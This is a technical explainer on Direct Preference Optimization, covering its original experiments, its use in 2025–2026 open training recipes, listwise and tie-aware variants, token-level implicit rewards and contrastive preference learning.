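In the first task, GPT-2-large had to continue a film review in a positive tone from its first two to eight tokens. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could check directly how well each method maximised reward under a KL penalty. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs for each opening, 150,000 in total. They did 22 training runs across the methods, with different settings for how far the policy could move, and measured reward and KL divergence after every 100 steps.

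DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even PPO runs that optimised the classifier's score directly. Those runs had the same objective as DPO and no errors from a learned reward model, so in theory they should have done at least as well. The result therefore reflects how hard PPO was to optimise, at least in the two implementations tested, and doesn't suggest that comparisons hold more information than the true reward.

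The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and an existing set of human preferences. There was no true reward to measure, so GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at temperature 0, where a model always writes its most likely next token. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. A model trained only to imitate the preferred summaries did not do significantly better than the model it started from. Rafailov and colleagues hadn't seriously tuned β, and they suggest that DPO could have scored higher.

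They also tried the two summarisers on news articles, which neither had seen in training. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%, again at temperature 0.

GPT-4's judgments depended on the wording of its instructions. In a study with human judges, people preferred DPO's summaries (at temperature 0.25) to PPO's best ones 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when told to pick the better and more concise summary, but 47% of the time when told only to pick the one that covered the main points better, which would put PPO ahead. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 with the simpler instructions favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and they used the instructions that mentioned concision for their main results. Two people judging the same pair in this comparison agreed only 65% of the time.

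The third task was to answer a single question from a user. The data came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set of 170,000 dialogues, and the model was Pythia-2.8B. GPT-4 compared each answer with the one that people had preferred in the dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred answers. It did about as well as, or better than, the computationally demanding method of generating 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scores highest.

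The dialogue task doesn't really test DPO against PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO. Together, the experiments are good evidence that DPO could match reinforcement learning on small models with much less work, but they don't show which is better when both are well tuned.

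DPO took a few months to catch on because, as Lambert recalls, people first had to find suitable data and settings, especially surprisingly low learning rates. The first popular success was Zephyr-β, an open chat model released in October 2023. Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B later used DPO or variants of it. Lambert thinks the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

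### Open training recipes of 2025 and 2026

Open training recipes still use DPO, usually as one stage among several and often with a modified loss. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, gives the typical order: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released all the data and code. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) put DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They note that most other recent attempts to build reasoning models had left out preference training, on the view that it mainly serves to match people's tastes. They used it to improve ability in mathematics and code, with 200,000 prompts and pairs in which a strong model's answer is preferred to a weak model's.

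They also tested how much of the benefit comes from the comparison itself. After supervised fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. More fine-tuning on the strong model's answers alone lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, each paired with a much worse one, raised it to 72.9. Imitating the preferred answers no longer helped, but the model could still learn from the difference between them and the worse ones. This fits the DPO loss, which depends on the two answers only through the gap between their implicit rewards.

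A second comparison looked at the stages. Averages on the same benchmarks, from one run of each, were as follows:

| Training of the 7B reasoning model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 72.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| All three | 74.1 |

The gains from DPO and from reinforcement learning partly add up, though with single runs, differences of about a point may be noise. DPO didn't improve every score. The score for following precise instructions fell from 77.9 to 75.9 after DPO, then rose to 82.3 after reinforcement learning. In the 32-billion-parameter chat model, DPO raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, from 42.2 to 69.7, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 59.8.

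Olmo 3 modifies the loss derived above by dividing each answer's log policy ratio by the answer's length in tokens before taking the difference. It sets β to 5, compared with 0.1 in 2023, but this β multiplies a per-token average. For two answers of 500 tokens each, it is equivalent to a β of 0.01 in the original loss. Dividing by length is a practical change that doesn't follow from the derivation, which uses the sum over tokens.

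Liquid AI's small LFM2 models are trained with the same form after supervised fine-tuning, also with β = 5, on about 700,000 conversations. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the developers sampled five answers per conversation from the model itself, had a panel of language models score them along with the answers already in the data, and paired the best with the worst. Their general loss can also include a minimum margin between the answers and a term that depends on each answer's own implicit reward as well as on the gap. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reruns the recipe of the older OLMo 2 1B, which uses length-normalised DPO with β = 5 followed by two rounds of reinforcement learning.

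The original sum is still used. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) runs experiments with both the sum, which it treats as the standard setting, and the length-normalised loss, which it treats as the OLMo setting.

Some post-training recipes end with DPO. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it as the last step, with the same preference data as the Olmo 3 chat models. Mistral also uses it last for its Ministral 3 models, which have 3, 8 or 14 billion parameters. The chat versions get DPO after supervised fine-tuning, and the reasoning versions get it after reinforcement learning, to improve their conversation.

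Mistral's variant changes both the data and the labels. As *Ministral 3* (2026) explains, the current policy writes two new answers to each prompt during training, and a reward model estimates the probability p that the first is better. Answers that get stuck in an endless loop lose automatically. The loss then counts both possible results, each weighted by its probability. Apart from a rescaling of β, this amounts to

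loss = −p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u)

where u is the margin of the first answer over the second. The push on the pair is now proportional to p − σ(u). With p = 1 this is the ordinary DPO weight. With p = 0.73 it vanishes at a margin of 1, so a single pair with a graded label gives the same balance that the earlier example needed many conflicting labels to reach. Mistral's developers report that the version with fresh answers matched people's preferences significantly better than DPO on a fixed dataset.

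Sampling new answers makes DPO less simple, and some developers return to reinforcement learning instead. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) trains on open-ended requests with an open reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm. Its developers considered DPO but rejected it because they wanted to apply the reward to their own model's outputs rather than to a fixed set of pairs.

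## Rankings, choices from a set, and ties

A judge who sees several answers to one prompt might rank them all, choose a favourite or call two of them equal. Each kind of judgement needs its own probability formula. The partition function cancels in all of them, as it does for pairs, because every answer responds to the same prompt.

### A ranking as a chain of choices

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of K outputs, then the best of the K − 1 that are left, and so on until one remains. At each stage, the probability of picking an output is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the outputs still available. Machine learning researchers call this formula a softmax. Writing r₁ for the reward of the first-placed output, r₂ for the second and so on,

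P(ranking) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K)] × exp(r₂) / [exp(r₂) + … + exp(r_K)] × …

The last factor is always 1, because only one output is left. With two outputs, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. The formula assumes that the odds between two outputs don't depend on what else is on the list, which is a strong claim about how people choose.

In the three-response example, the exponentials of the rewards are 1 for A, 2.718 for B and 7.389 for C, which add up to 11.107. The judge puts C first with probability 7.389/11.107 = 0.665, then prefers B to A with probability 2.718/3.718 = 0.731. The ranking C, B, A therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The same calculation for the other rankings gives:

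| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| C, B, A | 0.486 |
| B, C, A | 0.216 |
| C, A, B | 0.179 |
| A, C, B | 0.066 |
| B, A, C | 0.029 |
| A, B, C | 0.024 |

C is above B in three of these rankings. Their probabilities add up to 0.731, which is the Bradley-Terry probability that C is preferred to B.

To get a training loss, replace each reward with h(y) + β log Z(x), where h(y) is the implicit reward. As with pairs, every term in the first stage then has the factor Z(x)^β, which divides out. The same happens at every later stage, which has the same form with fewer terms. *C2-DPO* (2025) lays the loss out this way, as K − 1 softmax classifications with Z(x) in every term before it cancels. What remains is

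P(ranking) = exp(h(y₁)) / [exp(h(y₁)) + … + exp(h(y_K))] × exp(h(y₂)) / [exp(h(y₂)) + … + exp(h(y_K))] × …

At β = 1, exp(h(y)) is the policy ratio. The optimal policy's ratios are 0.358, 0.973 and 2.646, which sum to 3.977, and 2.646/3.977 is again 0.665.

The loss is minus the log of this probability. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) identifies it as ListMLE, a loss from 2008 research on ranking algorithms. The new part is the score, which comes from the policy.

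The sum of 11.107 in the first stage differs from Z(x) in two ways. It has one term for each of the K outputs on the judge's list, so it is easy to compute, while Z(x) has a term for every output the model could write. Z(x) also weights each term by the reference policy's probability, while the first-stage sum weights all the listed outputs equally. In the example the list contains every possible response, so only the weighting differs, and Z(x) comes to 2.793 at β = 1. The weighting is also why the judge puts C first with probability 0.665 but the optimal policy writes C with probability only 0.529.

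### Choosing only the best

Often the judge names only a favourite. To get the probability of that choice, add up all the rankings that start with it. For C, these are C, B, A and C, A, B, with a total of 0.486 + 0.179 = 0.665. This is simply the first stage of the chain, because the later stages cover every possible order of the rest and add up to one. The loss is then a single softmax over K outputs:

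loss = −log {exp(h(y_w)) / [exp(h(y₁)) + … + exp(h(y_K))]}

In *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2024), Chen, Tan and colleagues call this loss S-DPO and use it to train language models to recommend films, books and music. The prompt describes a user's past choices, the winner is the user's next choice, and the losers are other items picked at random. With one loser, S-DPO is ordinary DPO. With several, it pushes the winner up and divides the downward push among the losers in proportion to exp(h(y)), so the loser that the current policy scores highest gets the largest share. If C wins and the implicit rewards are already correct, B gets 73% of the downward push and A gets 27%. *STAIF* (2026) uses the same softmax to train models to follow complex instructions.

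Losses of this form are common in contrastive learning, where a model learns to pick a true match from among decoys. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) starts from that idea and needs no assumption about judges. Suppose someone draws one output from the optimal policy and K − 1 from the reference policy, then shuffles them. The probability that a given output came from the optimal policy is its ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) divided by the sum of the K ratios. Each ratio equals exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x), so Z(x) cancels here too, leaving a softmax of r/β.

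InfoNCA uses numerical scores for all K outputs. It gives each output a target probability, the softmax of the scores divided by a temperature, instead of counting one output as the winner. At a temperature of 1, scores of 0, 1 and 2 give targets of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. As the temperature falls to zero, the best output's target rises to 1 and the loss becomes the S-DPO loss.

Graded targets also limit the margins between implicit rewards. With only one ranking or one favourite per list, the loss keeps falling as the winner's margin grows, and DPO has the same problem with one label per pair. With graded targets, the loss is lowest when the gaps between implicit rewards equal the gaps between scores divided by the temperature. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) makes a similar argument for a listwise loss on image diffusion models.

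A judge may also mark several outputs as good without ordering them. The probability that B and C both rank above A is the sum of the probabilities of the two possible orders, 0.486 + 0.216 = 0.702. For ten good outputs, the sum would have 3.6 million terms. *Mult-DPO* (2026) replaces this sum with a simpler multinomial formula that gives a lower bound on the exact probability.

### Full rankings against pairs

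A developer with a ranking can also split it into pairs and use ordinary DPO. A ranking of K outputs gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four gives six. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, note that OpenAI split rankings into all their pairs when it trained InstructGPT, while many academic studies keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs.

These choices change what the policy learns from the same judgement. Suppose a judge ranks the three responses C, B, A, β = 1, and the policy starts as a copy of the reference. With a step size of 1, the first update changes the logits as follows:

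| What the loss uses | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst only | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| All three pairs | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Only that C is best | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Full ranking | +0.67 | +0.17 | −0.83 |

Comparing only the best and worst outputs gives no information about B. Naming only the favourite pushes B and A down equally. Splitting the ranking into all three pairs uses the whole order, but at this first step B's win and loss cancel.

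The three pairs are not independent. If a ranking has C above B and B above A, then C must be above A, yet the DPO loss treats that third pair as evidence from a new comparison. Multiplying the three pair probabilities gives 0.731 × 0.881 × 0.731 = 0.471 for the ranking C, B, A, rather than 0.486. If the three comparisons were independent, 13% of the time they would form a circle, which is impossible in a ranking, with C beating B, B beating A and A beating C, or the reverse.

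Some losses described as listwise make the same assumption. *Listwise Preference Alignment Optimization for Tail Item Recommendation* (2025) computes the probability that one output beats all the others by multiplying its pair probabilities. For C this gives 0.644 instead of 0.665, a small error, but the error grows quickly with the length of the list. Among ten equally good outputs, each should be the favourite with probability 1/10, but the product gives (1/2)⁹, or 1/512.

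*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) notes that under the Plackett-Luce model, comparisons between pairs that share no output are independent. A ranking of four outputs therefore gives only two independent comparisons, although it contains six pairs. According to the paper, even this independence is doubtful for people. If a list contained several copies of the same two items, one judge would be unlikely to rank each pair of copies independently.

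Splitting rankings into pairs still leads to the right rewards given enough data, but the estimates are less precise. Each pair on its own follows the Bradley-Terry model, as the sum of 0.731 in the table of rankings shows, so the average update to the policy is zero at the true rewards. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that both methods converge and that the full-ranking estimate has the smaller error in large samples. In simulations with 10 to 500 rankings, the full-ranking estimate also had the smaller error for lists of four, and its advantage was larger for lists of nine. Their guarantee for finite samples is better for split pairs, but they think this is because their proof is loose. The simulated judges followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly, so the simulations don't show which method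 works better with real judges.

Some methods are intermediate. LiPO, as *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes it, keeps the pairs but weights each one by how much it contributes to a measure of ranking quality. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* treats all the specified comparisons within a group of responses as one ranking event.

### Experiments with lists

Tang and Feng ran the most direct test of the losses on language models. They collected several responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in different ways. GPT-4.1-mini compared the trained models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models. The table gives win rates in percent. The length-controlled column adjusts for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

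| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Softmax, best only | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 |
| Softmax, top two in order | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |

The second and fourth rows use the same information: the top two responses and their order. The chain of softmaxes beat the split pairs by 9 points on AlpacaEval 2 (7 after length control) and 6 on Arena-Hard. Splitting did worse even than DPO on a single pair, possibly because the overlapping pairs repeat the same evidence and push the policy too far.

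The case for using lists instead of a single well-chosen pair is weaker. The softmax on the best response gained 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 but almost nothing after controlling for length, so longer answers probably explain much of the gain. On Arena-Hard it gained 3 points, with overlapping confidence intervals.

Ranking more places didn't clearly help either. Tang and Feng tested this with Mallows-RMJ, a different choice model in which only the order of the rewards matters. Z(x) cancels there too, because adding the same number to every reward doesn't change their order. Using the top one, two, three or four of five responses gave win rates of 51.2, 53.0, 52.6 and 51.1 on AlpacaEval 2, with standard errors of about 1.7. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to order reliably. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses that problem by building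 uncertainty about each list's ranking into the Plackett-Luce loss.

Two earlier studies also found that a softmax over the whole list did better than pairs, by smaller amounts. Chen, Tan and colleagues compared DPO with one loser, DPO with three losers in separate pairs, and S-DPO with three losers. On film recommendations, the model's first suggestion was right 49.5% of the time with either version of DPO and 52.6% with S-DPO. On books, it was right 63.8% of the time with one loser, 66.3% with three losers in pairs and 66.6% with S-DPO, so nearly all the gain came from having more losers. S-DPO also needs less compute because it processes the winner once instead of once per pair. With three losers, it processes four outputs rather than six.

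Chen, He and colleagues used a dataset with four responses per prompt, each scored by GPT-4. On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality scored out of 10, DPO got 7.34 with one pair per prompt, 7.22 with the best response paired with each of the others, and 7.38 with all six pairs. InfoNCA got 7.63, but it used the scores, while DPO used only their order, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on a list rather than on pairs. The DPO model trained on the best response paired with each of the others beat the one-pair model in 58.1% of direct comparisons, slightly more than InfoNCA's 56.9%.

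The same difficulty affects *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025). Its method averaged 46.2 on six benchmarks with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 43.7 for DPO. But its targets also combine several dimensions of preference.

### Ties

The Bradley-Terry model gives no probability to a tie. If two outputs have equal rewards, each wins with probability 0.5. Developers usually handle this by discarding close comparisons. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) cite Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs of similar responses before DPO, and test two older statistical models that use ties instead of discarding them.

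Rao and Kupper proposed the first in 1967. They reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences and will call a tie when the difference falls below some threshold α. With u for the margin, h(y₁) − h(y₂), the probabilities are

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(u − α)

P(y₂ beats y₁) = σ(−u − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(u − α) − σ(−u − α)

Z(x) has already cancelled in u, so it appears in none of them. When α = 0, ties vanish and the Bradley-Terry model returns.

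Davidson's model of 1970 instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. Both models have one number that sets how common ties are. Chen, Yang and colleagues chose it so that two equally good outputs tie half the time, which for Rao and Kupper means α = log 3, or 1.10. For C against B, with a gap of 1, the models then give:

| Model | C wins | Tie | B wins |
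|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.731 | 0 | 0.269 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 |
| Davidson | 0.388 | 0.470 | 0.143 |

In Davidson's model, C is still 2.72 times as likely to win as B, as in Bradley-Terry. In Rao and Kupper's model, C is about 4.4 times as likely to win, because the threshold removes a larger share of the weaker output's wins. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends Davidson's model to choices among more than two items.

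In training, a pair with a clear winner raises the margin, as in DPO, and a tied pair moves it towards zero, whichever output is ahead. Ordinary DPO can't do this with a single label, because the label has to mark one of the tied outputs as the winner, and training then raises the margin in that output's favour.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the models on two translation tasks and on summaries of Reddit posts. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst versions became a clear pair and the two different versions with the closest scores a tied pair, so half the pairs were ties. For summaries, the researchers first trained a model with DPO and, for each post, counted the pair with the smallest margin as a tie, which made about 15% of pairs ties.

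Adding the tied pairs to the training data made ordinary DPO perform worse at nearly every level of KL divergence from the reference policy, but did not do so for either of the tie models. With the ties included, those models reached about the same best performance as DPO trained only on clear pairs, while staying closer to the reference policy. The smaller divergence makes sense because a margin of zero on a tied pair means that the policy keeps the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities the same as in the reference.

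The tie models also distinguished better between close and clear comparisons. On new translation pairs, at β = 0.1, DPO trained only on clear pairs gave tied outputs margins that averaged near zero but had a standard deviation of 13.2, so it often assigned a probability close to 1 to one of two nearly equal translations being better. Training with Rao and Kupper's model and including the tied pairs reduced the standard deviation to 1.3 and raised accuracy at classifying pairs as clear or tied, by Rao and Kupper's formula, from 60% to 73%. However, all these ties came from an automatic metric or a trained model's own margins, and ties that people mark may be noisier.

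## Trajectories scored step by step

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, but the original derivation of DPO treats the whole answer as a single choice. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO again with every token as a separate action. Each unfinished output then has its own normaliser, whereas the original derivation had one per prompt. These normalisers all cancel when two finished answers to the same prompt are compared, so the loss is unchanged. The new derivation gives meaning to the implicit reward of a single token and shows what goes wrong when people compare unfinished pieces of behaviour.

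### A value for every prefix

The state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action a_t is the next token. Each token has a reward r(s_t, a_t), and these rewards add up to the reward of the output. Often every token but the last has a reward of zero, because the judge only scores the finished answer.

The soft value V(s_t) is the best achievable reward minus penalty from state s_t onwards. It is zero once the output is finished. After choosing token a_t, the policy collects its reward and can then achieve the value of the next state:

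Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1})

Choosing the next token is now the same problem as choosing a whole output, with Q in place of the reward. The solution therefore has the same form:

V(s_t) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s_t) exp(Q(s_t, a)/β)

π*(a|s_t) = π_ref(a|s_t) exp([Q(s_t, a) − V(s_t)]/β)

The equations for Q and V together make up the soft Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. Taking logs of the last line and substituting for Q gives the implicit reward of one token:

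β log [π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)] = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Reinforcement learning researchers call the right-hand side the advantage of the action. Adding up this equation over an output's tokens gives the implicit reward of the whole output. The value of each intermediate state cancels, because it is added at the step that leads to that state and subtracted at the step that leaves it. The value at the end is zero, so the total is the sum of the rewards minus V(start). Since V(start) is β log Z(x), this is the same formula as for whole outputs, and V(start) cancels when we subtract the implicit rewards of two answers to the same prompt.

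The values of prefixes are about as hard to compute as Z(x). The sum in V(s_t) has only one term per token in the vocabulary, but each term contains the value of the next state, which depends on everything the model could generate after it.

### A tree with two steps

Suppose a user asks "Is the museum open?" on a day when it is closed but will open tomorrow. The reference policy starts with "Not" or "Open", each with probability 0.5. After "Not" it writes "today" or "ever", and after "Open" it writes "tomorrow" or "today", again with probability 0.5 each. The rewards come with the second token: 2 for "Not today", 1 for "Open tomorrow" and 0 for the other two answers. With β = 1, we work backwards from the end:

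V("Not") = log(0.5 × e² + 0.5 × e⁰) = log 4.195 = 1.434

V("Open") = log(0.5 × e¹ + 0.5 × e⁰) = log 1.859 = 0.620

V(start) = log(0.5 × 4.195 + 0.5 × 1.859) = log 3.027 = 1.108

| Output | Implicit reward of first token | Implicit reward of second token | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not today" | 0.326 | 0.566 | 0.892 | 2 |
| "Not ever" | 0.326 | −1.434 | −1.108 | 0 |
| "Open tomorrow" | −0.487 | 0.380 | −0.108 | 1 |
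| "Open today" | −0.487 | −0.620 | −1.108 | 0 |

Up to rounding, each total is the output's reward minus 1.108. The total for "Not today" is exactly 1 higher than the total for "Open tomorrow", so the formula predicts that a judge prefers "Not today" with probability 0.73, the same probability the rewards give.

This works only if the state and action together determine the next state, as they do in plain text. When a tool or a robot's surroundings make the next state random, its expected value can differ from the value of the state actually reached, and the difference stays in the sum. The two outputs must also start from the same state, so that their V(start) terms cancel, and both must be finished. If we stop after one token, "Not" and "Open" both have a reward of 0, but their implicit rewards differ by 0.814, which is V("Not") − V("Open").

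The cancellation also depends on assuming the best possible continuation after each token. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a different objective, in which the policy chooses each token as if the reference policy would write the rest. The resulting formula for Q contains a partition function at every prefix. Two answers pass through different prefixes, so these terms don't cancel as Z(x) does in DPO. Zeng and colleagues instead remove them within each step by subtracting the average of Q over the reference policy's choices. This adds a term to the loss, the KL divergence of the reference policy from the trained policy at each prefix, summed along the answer. A developer can compute it exactly from the two models' next-token probabilities. The optimal policy also changes, and in the museum example it would write "Not" with probability 0.62,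 compared with 0.69 for π*.

### What a token's implicit reward can tell us

Suppose someone awards 1 point when the model writes "Not" and deducts 1 point for the next token, whatever it is. The total reward of every answer stays the same. V("Not") falls by 1 to 0.434, but Q for the token "Not" is still 1 + 0.434 = 1.434. So π* and the implicit-reward columns of the table don't change.

This is an example of potential-based shaping, which adds Φ(next state) − Φ(this state) to each step's reward for some function Φ. Reinforcement learning researchers have known since 1999 that shaping doesn't change which policy is best. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that it doesn't change preferences between finished outputs either. They also prove that per-token log policy ratios can represent every class of rewards that differ only by shaping. This extends the earlier result that DPO's change of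 variables loses no generality.

Under π*, a token's implicit reward measures how much choosing that token changed the best score still within reach, so we can't use it to work out at which token a reward arrived. "Open" has a reward of zero but an implicit reward of −0.487, because it rules out the best answer. Such a measure is arguably what people want from credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps made an outcome good or bad.

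A policy trained on a limited number of pairs may not give the same information. The DPO loss depends on an answer's tokens only through the sum of their log ratios. The first token's share of that sum depends on the probability of "Not", which is the total probability of all answers that start with "Not" (0.610 for "Not today" plus 0.083 for "Not ever"). If the data never includes "Not ever", the loss doesn't determine how the sum is split between "Not" and "today", and the split depends on how the network generalises from other examples.

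### Evidence on credit and search

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues examined this using Pythia-2.8B, trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant who had asked for $38,000 to $45,000 was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed a correct summary to say that the offer was $250,000 for a management job, then computed the implicit reward of every token. The wrong salary and position stood out, while the scores of the other tokens hardly changed. This was encouraging because the model had been trained only on comparisons of whole summaries, but the example covers only a few hand-made errors, and the researchers called for larger studies.

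They also tested the prediction that beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial texts at each step, would improve the summaries. Searching for the continuation with the highest reward requires an estimate of the value of unfinished text, and developers often train a separate network for this. The prediction follows from the formula for one token's implicit reward, which makes searching for the most likely text under π* equivalent to searching with the true rewards, the reference policy's log-probabilities and the correct values. With GPT-4 as judge, five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% on 256 test posts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers interpret as over-optimisation of an imperfect learned reward.

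Later work has tested token credit on mathematics, where a step can be clearly wrong. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a log policy ratio on whether final answers are correct, then uses it to score the steps leading to those answers. This method did better than the baselines on the MATH benchmark, and additional training on step labels did not improve it further.

Finding the faulty step is harder. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a worked solution. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a model of this kind has an average F1 score of 23.8 out of 100 when it judges each step by the sum of log ratios from the start of the solution, and 25.4 when it uses only the tokens in that step. The second method fits the theory better, since the sum from the start also includes credit from earlier steps. Both scores are low compared with the average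 of 42.1 that *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists for Skywork-PRM-7B, a model trained on step-by-step labels, although that model may differ in other ways.

Results for ordinary DPO are similar. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that DPO's implicit rewards rank the better of two whole answers higher 72% of the time on held-out data. In an example pair, however, they failed to single out the words that mattered. A modified loss picked out those words more clearly. *Se-DPO* (2026) finds that the ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit rewards moves steadily towards the final ranking during training, but the top 20% of tokens at earlier checkpoints overlap only partly with the final top 20%. Implicit rewards carry some information about individual steps, but they are much more reliable as scores for whole answers.

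### Two ways to judge a segment

In robotics, people usually compare short segments of behaviour because whole trajectories take too long to watch. The segments often start in different states and stop before the task is finished, so the state values no longer cancel and the right formula depends on what people are judging.

Under the partial-return model, which Christiano and colleagues used, people compare the sums of the rewards within the two segments. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue for an alternative that some of them had proposed a year earlier. Under their regret model, people compare how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour:

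regret = V(first state) − [sum of rewards + V(last state)]

Here V is the ordinary value, with no KL penalty. In a random environment, the definition uses expected values at each step, so that bad luck doesn't count as a bad decision. The probability that the first segment is preferred is the logistic function of the second segment's regret minus the first's.

Knox and colleagues give an example in which an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Two segments each last two steps, so both have a partial return of −2, and the partial-return model predicts an even split. One segment follows the best route and has a regret of 0. The other wastes two steps and ends two steps farther from the goal than it began, so its regret is 4. The regret model predicts that people prefer the first segment 98% of the time.

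The same difference appears in the museum example. Here regret uses the soft values from the tree, so a segment's negative regret is the sum of its implicit rewards:

| Comparison | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" against "Open", both unfinished | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "today" after "Not" against "tomorrow" after "Open" | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| "Not today" against "Open tomorrow" | 0.73 | 0.73 |

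In the second row, the regret model predicts a nearly even split because each token is the better choice in its own situation. In the third row, the two models agree. Knox and colleagues show that they always agree when the environment is deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. We therefore can't use comparisons of finished chat answers to determine which model is right.

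Fitting a partial-return model when people judge by regret may do less harm than one would expect, because the learned "reward" is then an estimate of the advantage. Using the exact advantage as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, since the best action in every state scores zero and all others score less. Errors in the estimate can still give a loop of states a positive total, which an agent can collect repeatedly without finishing the task. Knox and colleagues suggest that methods based on partial return work well because they learn an approximate advantage, even though, in their view, partial return describes people's judgments poorly.

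### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, combine the regret model with the identity between advantages and log policies. They mostly work without a reference policy, in which case the identity is

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s)

where A* is the advantage under the optimal policy and α has the role of β. Substituting this into the regret model gives

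P(segment 1 beats segment 2) = σ(α Σ log π*(a_t|s_t) over segment 1 − α Σ log π*(a_t|s_t) over segment 2)

The full version also discounts later steps. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) replaces π* with the policy being trained and fits this formula to the labels, as DPO does. With a reference policy, each log-probability becomes a log policy ratio. DPO is then the special case in which both segments start from the same prompt and each segment is a single action, the whole answer.

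No normaliser appears, even when the segments start in different states. It doesn't need to cancel as it does in DPO, because the regret model already subtracts the value of the first state and adds the value of the last, so the sum of log ratios is the score itself. CPL therefore avoids a difficult computation by assuming that people judge by regret. If they actually judge by partial return, the missing state values matter. In the second row of the table, the log ratios give a gap of only 0.186, and we would need to add V("Not") − V("Open"), or 0.814, to get the true reward gap of 1.

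Using a policy also ensures that exp(A/α) adds up to one over all actions in every state, because a policy's probabilities do so by construction. A separate network for the advantage would have to enforce this constraint, which is very hard when actions are continuous, as in robotics.

With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, and some give high probability to actions that never occur in the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the losing segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. Raising the log-probabilities of both segments by the same amount now lowers the loss, so training tends to produce policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

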